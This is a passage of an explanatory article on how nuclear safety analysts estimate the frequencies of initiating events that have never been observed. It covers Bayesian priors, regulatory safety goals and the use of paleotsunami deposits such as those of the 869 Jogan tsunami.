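# Estimating the frequency of never-observed initiating events in nuclear probabilistic safety assessment

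## What a frequency means for an event that has never happened

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) is a method of estimating how often a nuclear power plant will have a serious accident. Analysts list the events that could start one, work out what else would have to fail before the reactor's fuel overheated, and add up the frequencies of the resulting accident sequences. In the United States the method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe it as essentially a modelling approach. Analysts calculate the frequency of an accident from the frequencies of its parts instead of counting past accidents.

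Some of those parts have a long record. Idaho National Laboratory's *SPAR Initiating Event Data and Results*, a table of average frequencies for US reactors dated February 2007, covers general transients, the ordinary disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. It bases the frequency for pressurized water reactors on 228 events in 304 years of operation. But no power reactor has had a large break in its main cooling pipes, and most sites have no record of a flood or earthquake big enough to overwhelm the plant. The analyst still has to enter a frequency for these events, because leaving one out has the same effect as entering zero.

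### From an initiating event to core damage

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the main international guide to the method, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (current edition 2024). The IAEA defines an initiating event as one that challenges normal operation and leads to core damage, either directly or if the plant's safety systems and operators do not respond successfully. Initiating events include pipe breaks, losses of power, and events caused by fires, earthquakes, floods, storms and aircraft crashes. The IAEA asks analysts to include events of very low frequency when the consequences could be large, such as the rupture of the reactor pressure vessel.

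For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree, a branching diagram of the systems that then work or fail, and uses fault trees to calculate the probability of each failure. A Level 1 PSA stops at core damage. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to the effects on people and land. The main result of Level 1 is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

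For each initiating event the calculation is a multiplication:

core damage frequency from the event = frequency of the event × probability of core damage if the event happens

If a flood has a frequency of 1e-4 per year (1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand) and one such flood in ten would damage the core, the flood contributes 1e-4 × 0.1 = 1e-5 per year to the core damage frequency. Engineers can reduce the 0.1 by raising pumps or sealing doors, and they can test much of the equipment on which it depends, but they cannot reduce or test the flood frequency. If the estimate of that frequency is ten times too low, the estimated contribution to core damage is also ten times too low.

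A hazard does not always cause an initiating event. For example, a plant may run through a hurricane without disturbance (GlobalSpec's 2022 catalogue entry for the US *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment*).

### The design basis and the hazard curve

The design basis is the set of events, with their magnitudes, that a plant must be able to withstand. Larger events, such as the tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, are beyond the design basis. Designers often categorize events by frequency. IAEA training material reproduces one such scheme for a pressurized water reactor. Disturbances that occur more often than 1e-2 per year must leave the plant able to resume operation, while accidents between 1e-2 and 1e-4 per year may damage no more than 1% of the fuel rods.

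Floods and earthquakes vary in size, so a single frequency cannot describe them. Analysts use a hazard curve, which plots annual exceedance frequency (how often per year the hazard exceeds a given size) against size. They then combine this curve with the plant's fragility, the probability that a structure or component fails at each size. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US hydroelectric dams, describes the same calculation for dams in earthquakes (FERC, 2020).

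The following figures are invented, for a plant with a design-basis flood of 6 metres.

| Flood level | Frequency of a flood in this band (per year) | Probability of core damage | Contribution (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 m | 9e-4 | 0.001 | 9e-7 |
| 6 to 7 m | 9e-5 | 0.1 | 9e-6 |
| above 7 m | 1e-5 | 1 | 1e-5 |

The total is about 2e-5 per year, and half of it comes from floods above 7 metres, the band with the least evidence. Floods between 5 and 6 metres, which the plant can handle, are nine times as frequent as all larger floods together but contribute under 5% of the total. This is typical of well-built plants, because protection against common events leaves most of the risk in rare ones.

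### From a frequency to a chance

Most PSAs treat initiating events as a Poisson process: events arrive at random, at a constant average rate λ, and the arrival of one has no effect on the timing of the next. The chance of at least one event in T years is then

1 − e^(−λT)

If λ is 1e-4 per year and a plant runs for 40 years, λT is 0.004 and the chance of at least one event is about 0.4%. Over 60 years, the chance is about 0.6%. For a hundred plants at separate sites, each with an independent flood frequency of 1e-4 per year, the chance that at least one has such a flood within 40 years is about 33%.

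Engineers often express the same frequency as its reciprocal, the return period, and call the 1e-4 event a "10,000-year flood". In the Poisson model, these floods do not follow a schedule, so a site that had one last year has the same 1e-4 chance of one this year. Over 10,000 years, the chance of no such flood is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The frequency usually comes from a model that extends a much shorter record, not from 10,000 years of observations.

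A short record without the event is very weak evidence of how rare the event is. If the true frequency of the flood is 1e-4 per year, the probability that a plant goes 40 years without one is 99.6%. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the probability is still 96%. Forty years without a flood therefore give the operator almost no reason to prefer the lower frequency.

The constant rate is an assumption, and climate change can make it false. The IAEA asks analysts to look for trends and to allow for them where a hazard is becoming more frequent. But it tells them to disregard a recent short-term decline unless they understand well the process that causes it.

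### Scatter and ignorance

Even someone who knew the exact rate could not say in which year the flood would come. Specialists call this unpredictability aleatory variability, the scatter that remains when the model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right, and more knowledge could reduce it.

Suppose two equally credible models of a river give frequencies of 1e-3 and 1e-5 per year for a damaging flood. The average is about 5e-4. Over 10,000 years that average would mean five floods, but there would be about ten under the first model and probably none under the second. The average expresses what the analyst believes, not a rate at which the river could flood. Course material from Idaho National Laboratory likewise treats probability in general as a measure of how plausible something is. If the analysts for twenty sites relied on the same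 wrong model, this epistemic error would not cancel out across the sites, because all twenty frequencies would be wrong in the same direction.

In practice, analysts put a probability distribution on each uncertain parameter and carry the distributions through the model. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) provides the statistical methods for this. For a natural hazard, analysts produce a family of hazard curves, one for each combination of assumptions. Uncertainty about the models themselves is harder to treat, and analysts usually explore it by repeating the calculation with other assumptions. The IAEA says that accident scenarios nobody has thought of cannot be treated explicitly.

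### Mean or median

Analysts eventually have to choose one number from the distribution, usually the median or the mean. The true frequency is as likely to be above the median as below it. For rare events the median and mean can differ greatly, because the uncertainty is multiplicative. For example, the median of 1e-6, 1e-5 and 1e-4 is 1e-5, but their mean is 3.7e-5 because the highest value is much larger than the other two.

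Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

so the mean always lies above the median, and the gap grows quickly with the uncertainty. The table takes a median of 5e-5 per year and widens the distribution around it.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Mean (per year) |
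|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 6e-5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3e-4 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 4.2e-4 |

The median is below a limit of 1e-4 per year in every row, but the mean exceeds it in two of the three. The same gap between mean and median appears in real entries. Idaho National Laboratory gives a mean of 3.9e-4 per year for a total loss of component cooling water, the system that cools pumps and other safety equipment. The median calculated from the distribution in that entry is about 1.8e-4 per year.

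One good reason to prefer the mean is that a PSA adds up many terms, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which is not generally true of medians. Another is that, for a single plant over a short period, the mean multiplied by the length of the period is very nearly the probability that the event will happen, allowing for uncertainty about the rate. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. In the last row of the table it is at about the 85th percentile, and a modest change in the weight on one pessimistic model can move it a long way. The median is steadier, but it does not reflect how high the frequencies in the pessimistic models are.

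Regulators have used both means and medians. The IAEA asks for the mean of each initiating-event frequency, but notes that safety goals often refer to a "point estimate", which may be a mean or a median. In the United States, users of an older NRC guide read the design earthquake from a median hazard curve at a fixed reference probability. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) offered an alternative that also accounts for how structures and equipment fail, and NRC staff now examine mean curves at the 1e-4 level.

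The engineers Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor object to setting the design earthquake by a mean annual probability of failure. They argue that the result is insensitive to uncertainty in the hazard and fragility curves, so an owner has little incentive to investigate a site more thoroughly. The arithmetic above weakens their argument somewhat, because a wider spread raises the mean. Still, two sites can have the same mean when geologists have studied one for decades and the other hardly at all, and the mean alone doesn't show that difference.

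### The numbers regulators use

The most familiar benchmarks are core damage frequencies of 1e-4 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1e-5 for future ones, which the IAEA quotes from its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of national practice in which the values span a factor of 100. A selection follows, with frequencies per reactor-year. An objective is a value to aim for, and a limit is binding.

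| Country | Core damage | Large release of radioactive material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1e-4, objective | 1e-5 (early release), objective |
| Japan | 1e-4, objective | 1e-6, objective |
| Switzerland | existing plants: 1e-4, limit; 1e-5, objective | 1e-6 (early release), objective |
| Finland | 1e-5, objective for existing plants, limit for new | 5e-7, objective for existing plants, limit for new |
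| Netherlands | 1e-6, limit | new plants must "practically eliminate" early releases |

Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. The US values are proxies for the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Regulators usually express this limit as 5e-7 per year.

Two plants that meet the same number may not be equally safe if their PSAs cover different events. The IAEA points out that its values of 1e-4 and 1e-5 were given without stating which events the PSA must cover, and assumes that they apply to all events. Gordon and colleagues report that France sets new plants an objective of 1e-6 for internal events alone and a limit of 1e-5 when hazards are included.

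The 1e-4 that NRC staff look up on an earthquake hazard curve is a different quantity from a 1e-4 core damage goal. If every earthquake above the 1e-4 level damaged the core, earthquakes alone would bring the core damage frequency up to the goal. Plants therefore need a margin beyond the design earthquake, and the PSA has to estimate its size.

Analysts also need a frequency below which they can drop a hazard from the study. The IAEA sets no universal cut-off and asks that it match the plant's overall core damage frequency. A hazard with a frequency of 1e-7 per year adds at most 1% to a total core damage frequency of 1e-5 per year, even if it always damages the core. The IAEA warns against dividing a hazard into so many size classes that each falls below the cut-off and the whole hazard is dropped. It does not allow analysts to screen out earthquake shaking at any site. A screening decision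 depends on the accuracy of the frequency estimate, and a hazard dropped in error gets no further analysis.

### Evidence when the count is zero

A long enough period without an event is evidence about its frequency. For the total loss of component cooling water, Idaho National Laboratory counted no events in 1,282 years of reactor operation and combined that zero with the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical starting assumption, to reach its mean of 3.9e-4 per year. According to a comment beside the entry, some incidents had come close to a complete loss. Such precursors are also evidence, and analysts can estimate the frequency of the full event from the partial failures that lead to it.

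For natural hazards, records may cover a longer period or a wider area than the plant's own. Sediments can preserve evidence of floods and tsunamis from before written history. Where a site has too little data, the IAEA accepts data from the surrounding region and, failing that, from the whole world, provided the analyst examines whether they apply to the site. Physical models of faults, storms and rivers extend the record to event sizes that nobody has observed.

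All of these require judgement, and sometimes there is little else to go on. The NRC says a significant level of judgement is unavoidable in earthquake studies, and recalls that two landmark studies of the central and eastern United States in the 1980s, both of which relied on experts, produced significantly different results. The large pipe break frequencies in the Idaho National Laboratory table also come from a panel of experts, with a mean of 1.33e-6 per year for pressurized water reactors. At that rate, a fleet of 400 such reactors would average one large break in about 1,900 years.

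## Estimating a rate from zero or a few events

The most direct evidence about how often an initiating event occurs is a count of the times it has happened over a known number of reactor-years. For the rarest events the count is zero, so dividing it by reactor-years gives a frequency of zero, even though an event such as a large pipe break is possible. To get a usable estimate, analysts have to add something to the count, and most of the disagreement is about what to add.

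Suppose a fleet has operated for 729 reactor-years without a particular event. A hundred reactors accumulate that much experience in a little over seven years.

Classical statistics gives an upper limit. If the true frequency is λ, the chance of no events in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore 3/T, which here is 4.1e-3 per year. The limit assumes only a Poisson process, but it is not an estimate of λ. Using it in a PSA alongside average values for other events would overstate this event's frequency. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical solution for a zero count and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian statistics.

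### The gamma-Poisson update

In a Bayesian calculation the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the frequency before the count comes in. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed count gives the posterior, the distribution after the count. For a Poisson process, the probability of n events in T years is

(λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

Analysts usually choose a gamma distribution for the prior. It has two parameters, α and β, its mean is α/β, and its density is proportional to

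λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Multiplying the two expressions and dropping the factors that do not contain λ leaves

λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. Therefore

posterior mean = (α + n) / (β + T)

A gamma prior works like an imaginary record of α events in β years, which the analyst adds to the real one. Analysts often choose it mainly because this makes the arithmetic easy. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) say in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the only other justification would be enough information to believe the true prior is a gamma.

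### The Jeffreys prior

An analyst with no earlier estimate still has to choose α and β. The usual choice in US practice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can fix a parameter. For a Poisson rate this makes the prior proportional to 1/√λ, which is the gamma formula with α = 0.5 and β = 0. The advantage of the construction is consistency: an analyst who works in frequencies and one who works in return periods reach equivalent answers. The prior is not a true probability distribution, because the area under it is infinite, but any period of observation turns it into one. The posterior mean is

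(n + 0.5) / T

With no events in 729 reactor-years, the mean is 6.9e-4 per year, the 5th percentile is 2.7e-6, and the 95th percentile is 2.6e-3, about a thousand times the 5th. The 95th percentile is below the classical limit of 4.1e-3 because the two numbers have different meanings. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the frequency is below 2.6e-3. The classical limit is the frequency at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 729 reactor-years.

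### The constrained noninformative prior

An analyst often has an earlier estimate, perhaps from similar equipment or a design study, but trusts only its mean. The constrained noninformative prior fixes the mean at that value and otherwise spreads the probability as widely as the same theory allows. For a Poisson rate, it is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 divided by the chosen mean. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe it as a way to use engineering judgement when the available data are generic or exist only as a summary.

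If the chosen mean is 1e-5 per year, β is 50,000 years. Adding 729 years without an event lowers the mean only slightly, to 0.5/50,729, or 9.9e-6 per year. The table compares this result with those from the Jeffreys prior and a uniform prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely.

| Prior | Mean after no events (per year) | 95th percentile after no events | Mean if there had been one event |
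|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 6.9e-4 | 2.6e-3 | 2.1e-3 |
| Uniform | 1.4e-3 | 4.1e-3 | 2.7e-3 |
| Constrained, mean 1e-5 | 9.9e-6 | 3.8e-5 | 3.0e-5 |

### Who supplies the number

The Jeffreys and constrained means differ by a factor of 70, although both analysts used the same 729 years of data. The chance of 729 years without an event is 99% if the true frequency is 1e-5 and 61% if it is 6.9e-4, so the record favours the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1, which is too little to settle which is right.

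With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate for an event that has never occurred depends only on the length of the record. Any event that has not happened in 729 reactor-years gets 6.9e-4 per reactor-year, whether it is a pipe break or a meteorite strike. With the constrained noninformative prior, the estimate comes almost entirely from the chosen prior mean of 1e-5 per reactor-year. Halving it would take 50,000 reactor-years without an event, or 125 years of operation for 400 reactors. The name "noninformative" is misleading, because this prior gives a probability of less than one in a trillion that the frequency is as high as 6.9e-4.

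The choice of prior can decide whether a plant meets its safety goal. If one such event in ten damages the core, the Jeffreys estimate adds 6.9e-5 per year to the core damage frequency, more than two-thirds of the 1e-4 objective for existing plants. The constrained estimate adds about 1e-6 per year. A reviewer given the lower estimate should therefore ask where the prior mean came from.

The gap is larger for large pipe breaks in pressurized water reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's 2007 table converts the expert panel's mean of 1.33e-6 into a gamma distribution with α = 0.42 and β of about 316,000 critical years (years in which the reactor is running). A thousand more critical years without a break would lower that mean by 0.3%. The same table lists 866.6 critical years of experience for small breaks in these reactors. If no large breaks occurred in that time, the Jeffreys prior would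 give a mean of 5.8e-4, more than 400 times the panel's figure.

### Borrowing from other plants

One plant's record is almost useless by itself. Forty years without an event give a Jeffreys mean of 1.3e-2 per year, which is far too high for most rare events. Pooling a hundred such plants lowers the mean to 1.3e-4 per year, but this hundredfold drop depends entirely on the assumption that all the plants share one frequency.

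Empirical Bayes relaxes that assumption. The analyst supposes that each plant has its own frequency, drawn from a gamma distribution that describes the whole fleet, and finds the α and β that best fit the counts at all the plants. That distribution then becomes the prior for any one plant. For the total loss of main feedwater, the normal supply of water that removes the reactor's heat, Idaho National Laboratory counted 84 events in 881.9 critical years and fitted α = 1.326 and β = 13.83, a mean of 0.096 per year. If a plant then runs for ten critical years, its estimate becomes 0.056 per year with no events and 0.27 with five. Its own data alone would give 0 and 0.5, so the prior moves both estimates towards the fleet average.

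Hierarchical Bayes also gives α and β their own probability distributions, so that each plant's estimate reflects uncertainty about the fleet. In the US tables, analysts approximate this by applying the Kass-Steffey adjustment to the empirical Bayes result.

If no plant has had the event, the empirical Bayes fit has no usable solution because there is no difference between plants to measure. A hierarchical calculation still produces a number, but it depends heavily on the distributions the analyst chose for α and β.

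Gribok and colleagues tested these methods on failures of five types of component at US plants. They estimated each plant's failure rate from the years 1998 to 2000 and compared it with the plant's rate from 2001 to 2015. Noninformative priors, applied to each plant's own data, gave the largest errors. A form of empirical Bayes that does not assume a gamma distribution was among the best, with errors sometimes half those from dividing failures by time. But it did worse than that division for 33 of the 99 plants with data on motor-driven pumps, and the gap was largest at plants with unusually many failures.

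Simple pooling also did well, although a statistical test had rejected the hypothesis that the plants shared one rate. These components fail far more often than large pipes break, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about events that have never been observed. The US tables apply the Jeffreys prior to pooled fleet data, and the experiment does not show that it works badly there.

Some regulators require the updating step. Kasperek, of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, reports that Swiss rules require the plant to combine generic industry data with its own for component failures and certain initiating events, including internal fires and floods.

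### Checking the prior against the data

An industry-wide distribution may not suit a particular plant. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, tell anyone who uses their distributions as priors to check first that the prior and the plant's data are consistent. The procedure is in the handbook by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues. The analyst uses the prior alone to calculate the probability of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. A very small probability, for instance below 5%, is a reason to doubt the prior or to ask what makes the plant different. For a gamma prior, the probability of no events in T years is

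(β / (β + T))^α

The constrained prior with a mean of 1e-5 gives a 99.3% probability of no events in 729 reactor-years, so the clean record passes the check easily. One event would have failed it, because the prior gives only a 0.7% probability of one or more. In that case the analyst should not simply report the updated mean of 3.0e-5, because the event would be evidence that the prior mean was wrong, and the updated mean would still depend mostly on that prior.

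The check is much weaker when the count is zero. Any prior with a mean far below 1/T will pass, so the analyst cannot use the check to tell a rate of 1e-5 per year from 1e-7. Even a constrained prior with a mean of 0.1 per year passes, because it gives zero events a probability of 8%, although 73 events would be expected at that rate. This does little harm, because the data pull the posterior mean down to 6.8e-4 per year. A prior that is too low is more dangerous, because nothing in the record will correct it until the event happens.

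### How the US industry tables treat empty categories

Ma and colleagues prepared the 2021 tables for the NRC, whose staff use them in their own risk models of US plants. Ma's team tries empirical Bayes first. If it gives no result, or a distribution so wide that its 5th percentile is more than four orders of magnitude below its mean, they pool the whole industry and use the Jeffreys prior. A category with no events therefore gets 0.5/T.

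The 2015 edition contains several such entries. Idaho National Laboratory counted no feedwater line breaks in 833.7 critical years at boiling water reactors and listed a mean of 6.0e-4 per year, with a 95th percentile of 2.3e-3. For steam line breaks inside the containment building of pressurized water reactors, it counted none in 1,662.6 critical years and listed a mean of 3.0e-4 per year.

The 2007 tables often combined the Jeffreys mean with the wider shape of the constrained prior. Ma and colleagues explain that analysts later dropped this hybrid because it put too much uncertainty into the final core damage frequency. The change matters when a category has one or two events. The loss of a vital direct-current supply, for example, occurred once in 1,282 critical years. The 95th percentile of its frequency was 8.4 times the median under the old method and would be 3.3 times under the new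 one. With no events, the two methods give the same distribution.

For some very rare component failures, analysts use data on a more common failure instead of relying on a record with no events. Ma and colleagues estimate the rate of large leaks by multiplying the rate of small leaks by 0.07 for pumps, valves and tanks, and by 0.1 or 0.2 for pipes, depending on the system.

### Constant rates, similar plants and complete definitions

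The formula (n + 0.5)/T requires a constant frequency over the whole record. US performance has improved, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* gives this as the reason why the 2020 update mostly uses only the latest 15 years of data. For an event that has never happened, a shorter window raises the estimate, because T is smaller and the count is still zero. For this reason, Ma and colleagues kept a longer period for the many initiating events that need one.

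A data window can also leave out relevant events. The 2007 entry for small breaks in pressurized water reactors shows no events in 866.6 critical years, but a comment beside it records leaks from pump seals in the early 1980s. One such leak inside the window would have roughly tripled the estimate of 5.8e-4 per critical year. If pipes become more likely to break as they age, decades of data from young pipes may also be a poor guide to the break rate of old ones.

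Pooling also assumes that the plants are similar. Instrument air is the compressed air that operates many valves. In the 2007 data on its total loss, boiling water reactors had three events at three different plants. Pressurized water reactors also had three, but two of them were at one plant, and Idaho National Laboratory gave that category a much wider distribution. A count of zero provides no such evidence about whether plants differ.

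The assumption is worst for natural hazards, because a plant beside an estuary and one on a high plateau have different flood frequencies. Reactor-years also overstate the evidence when several reactors share a site. If every site in the 729-year example had two reactors, the record would contain only about 365 site-years.

Analysts must also decide what counts as the event. Idaho National Laboratory's 2007 entry for the total loss of emergency service water, which carries heat away from safety equipment, lists no events in 1,269 critical years and a mean of 3.9e-4 per critical year. The database contained a complete service water failure at the Harris plant, but the analysts excluded it because it occurred in a different system. Counting it would have raised the mean to 1.2e-3. For common events, a single decision matters much less. According to *Initiating Event Frequencies and Trends 2011*,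 a 2009 review moved several events from loss of the condenser heat sink to general transients. The transient category for boiling water reactors already held about 150 events, so a few more hardly changed its estimate.

### Objections to "noninformative" priors

Zio (2026), in *Non-informative Priors*, gives the usual argument for noninformative priors, which is that they make the result depend on the data and not on the analyst's beliefs. Critics reply that every prior contains beliefs, and that calling one noninformative only hides them. Fullwood, Erdmann and colleagues (1977) made this point about the probability that a system fails when called upon. They calculated that using no prior information is equivalent to assuming an average failure probability of 50% before any test, which is absurd for a system as reliable as a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

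Zio lists uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors as candidates, each with different properties. With no events in T years, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1/T, twice the Jeffreys mean. A prior proportional to 1/λ, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, gives no valid posterior in that case. Gribok and colleagues add that the Jeffreys prior violates the likelihood principle, the rule that conclusions should depend on the observed data and not on the plan for collecting them. The Jeffreys prior changes depending on whether the analyst planned to watch for a fixed time or until the first event.

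A more serious problem for a PSA is that the total estimated rate grows with the number of categories. Suppose an analyst divides accidents into 20 categories, none of which has occurred in 729 reactor-years. Each gets a rate of 6.9e-4 per reactor-year, and together they come to 1.4e-2. At that rate the fleet would be expected to have had about ten of these events, but it had none. If the analyst had treated the 20 categories as one, the total would have been 6.9e-4. Category lists do grow in practice. Idaho National Laboratory added several categories to its list in the 2010 update so that the risk models could be more detailed. An analyst can estimate the total first and then divide it among the categories, but the division needs judgement, which the noninformative prior was supposed to avoid.

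Defenders have good answers to some of these criticisms. The choice among the common priors matters less as events accumulate. After ten events, the uniform and Jeffreys means differ by about 5%, and Atwood and Vaurio note that even a few failures make the conclusions much more stable. With no events the two means differ by a factor of two, which is small beside the factor of 70 that an unexplained prior mean can introduce. Anyone can also reproduce the Jeffreys mean for zero events, 0.5/T, from the record, whereas checking a panel's estimate of 1e-5 requires examining the panel.

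The Jeffreys estimate is usually too high for a truly rare event, and in a safety study overestimating is normally better than underestimating. But an inflated pipe-break frequency can make floods look unimportant by comparison, and engineers may then spend money on the wrong protection. It is reasonable to keep 0.5/T where the event contributes little to core damage even at that frequency, and to look for better evidence where the event dominates the result.

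More reactor experience is unlikely to provide that evidence. To bring the classical 95% limit down to 1e-4 per year, a fleet needs about 30,000 reactor-years without the event, or 75 years for 400 reactors. Core-damage accidents have occurred, so analysts can compare the estimated total core-damage frequency with an observed count, but they cannot do this for most of the individual contributions to it. For a flood at a particular site, the 30,000 years must come from that site or others like it. No operator has records that long, though geological evidence can sometimes extend them.

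## Lengthening the record with tsunami deposits and ancient floods

Sediment left by floods and tsunamis can lengthen the record by thousands of years. In Japan, ground-movement measurements cover about 130 years and reliable historical documents about 400. Fujiwara, Goto and colleagues (2020), in *Paleotsunami research along the Nankai Trough and Ryukyu Trench subduction zones*, say that the geological record is biased by age and region and towards larger events, but covers more time than any other.

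The Jeffreys formula, (n + 0.5)/T, shows how a longer record changes the frequency estimate. Suppose a river gauge has run for 100 years without recording a flood high enough to overwhelm a plant, and geologists then search for traces of such floods over the last 4,000 years.

| Evidence | Calculation | Mean frequency (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| No such flood in 100 gauged years | 0.5/100 | 5e-3 |
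| No such flood in 4,000 years | 0.5/4,000 | 1.25e-4 |
| Two such floods in 4,000 years | 2.5/4,000 | 6.3e-4 |
| Two found in 4,000 years, but only half of such floods leave a trace | 2.5/2,000 | 1.3e-3 |

Even finding two damaging floods lowers the estimate to an eighth of the gauge-only value, because the gauge record was too short to rule out high frequencies. If each flood has a probability p of leaving a trace that geologists can find, the formula becomes (n + 0.5)/(pT), so the effective record in the last row is only 2,000 years long. Nobody can measure p directly for a 4,000-year-old flood.

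### Recognising and dating a tsunami deposit

A tsunami picks up sand near the shore, carries it inland and drops it as the water slows. Where mud or peat normally accumulates, the sand forms a distinct layer. Geologists call such a layer an event deposit until they know its cause, because river floods, storm waves and landslides can leave similar layers.

On a coast, storm deposits are the hardest to distinguish from tsunami deposits. Because a storm wave lasts seconds while a tsunami can flow inland for many minutes, tsunami sand usually reaches further from the beach and forms a thinner, more continuous sheet. Geologists take cores along lines running inland and check whether the same layer continues from one core to the next. They also look for the shells of marine microorganisms and for written accounts of a flood that matches the layer's date.

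These tests often give no clear answer. In *Study on Tsunami Evaluation Methods and Estimation of Source Models*, Michiguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), from the secretariat of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), looked for traces of a tsunami that struck northeastern Japan in 1611. At a few sites they found layers of about the right age, but they could not follow them through neighbouring cores and so could not tell whether a tsunami had left them. Their analysis of diatoms, microscopic algae with durable shells, did not help either.

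The team sorted event deposits into six classes of reliability. The highest class requires both geological and historical evidence of a tsunami. Lower classes include layers of seawater origin and layers that only resemble modern tsunami deposits. None of the roughly 400 layers the team took from 24 publications reached the highest class, and neither did any it found itself.

To date a layer, geologists usually measure radiocarbon in plant fragments from the peat just above and below it. Plants stop absorbing carbon when they die, and the radiocarbon left in them then halves about every 5,730 years. Fragments below the layer give its earliest date, and those above give its latest. In the best core from Aomori, in the far north of Japan's main island, Michiguchi's team used several such dates to place a layer between 1506 and 1655. That range includes 1611, but also 1637, the approximate date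 other researchers gave a tsunami deposit in Hokkaido, the island to the north.

### The Jogan tsunami of 869

The best-known test of the method concerns the Jogan tsunami of 869, which flooded the plain around Sendai. A court chronicle describes violent shaking and widespread flooding. Between 2004 and 2010, geologists examined the layers beneath rice fields at 399 locations along 180 km of coast, mainly south of Sendai. According to *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* (2012), the Jogan sand extended at least 1.5 km inland across several lowlands. Older sand layers suggested that such tsunamis recurred every 500 to 800 years.

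That interval corresponds to a frequency of 1.3e-3 to 2e-3 per year, more than ten times the 1e-4 level at which NRC staff examine earthquake hazard curves. This is the frequency of tsunamis that flood the plain. Estimating how often the water reaches a given level at a particular plant requires a further calculation, which starts from the earthquake that caused the tsunami.

*Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) describes how Okamura's group at a Japanese government research institute estimated the size of the earthquake from the sand the tsunami left. They first located the old shoreline, which on the Sendai Plain was 1 to 1.5 km inland of today's. They then simulated tsunamis from several types and sizes of earthquake, each with an assumed fault length, width, depth and slip (the distance the two sides move), and compared the flooded area with the extent of the sand.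 The simulated tsunami that flooded the land as far as the sand came from 7 metres of slip on a fault 200 km long and 100 km wide.

Seismologists calculate an earthquake's seismic moment by multiplying the fault's area by its slip and by the stiffness of the rock. The magnitude is

magnitude = (2/3) × (log₁₀ moment − 9.1)

with the moment in newton-metres. With a typical stiffness of 3.5 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, the moment is 4.9 × 10²¹ and the magnitude 8.4. Okamura's group reported 8.4 or larger. The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9.0, which means a moment about eight times as large.

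The estimate fell short partly because the group matched the edge of the simulated flood to the edge of the sand. In 2011 the water ran 1 to 2 km further inland than the sand it left behind, so an earthquake fitted to the edge of the sand is a minimum estimate. The group was also unsure how far north and south the flooding had extended. According to the 2012 paper on the survey, the group did not consider a longer fault because Jogan deposits are difficult to identify on the Sanriku coast, north of Sendai, where the shape of the land is unfavourable and there is no volcanic ash layer to help. However, doubling the fault's length would have raised the magnitude by only 0.2, so most of the gap came from the much larger slip in 2011.

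The deposits were a better guide to the 2011 flooding than the magnitude derived from them. Okamura found no major difference between the areas of the Sendai Plain flooded by the Jogan and 2011 tsunamis. His institute had given its results to the government's earthquake research headquarters in spring 2010, and the headquarters had almost finished its evaluation when the 2011 earthquake struck. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi knew of the Jogan work but had not yet raised the plant's defences.

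Fujiwara and colleagues describe how Japan changed its policy in 2011, after the disaster, to use all kinds of evidence, including geology, and to plan for two levels of tsunami. The first is the largest known to occur on a timescale of centuries, and engineers design seawalls for it. The second is the largest possible tsunami, whose size officials estimate from deposits and movements of the Earth's crust.

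### How uncertain deposits affect the estimated earthquake

Michiguchi's team tried to measure how much doubtful layers affect the inferred earthquake. They assembled 209 possible sources for the 1611 tsunami, with magnitudes from 7.9 to 9.4. For each source, they simulated flooding and sand movement in 18 areas with three grain sizes, for a total of 11,286 simulations. They scored each source by how well it reproduced the observed layers, giving reliable layers more weight.

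They first tested the sand model on the 2011 tsunami. For a wave about 10 metres high at the shore, the model spread sand over about 80% of the flooded area in one part of the Sendai Plain. Field surveys had found that the sand reached 60 to 70% of the way to the edge of the flood. The model is reasonably accurate but carries sand slightly too far.

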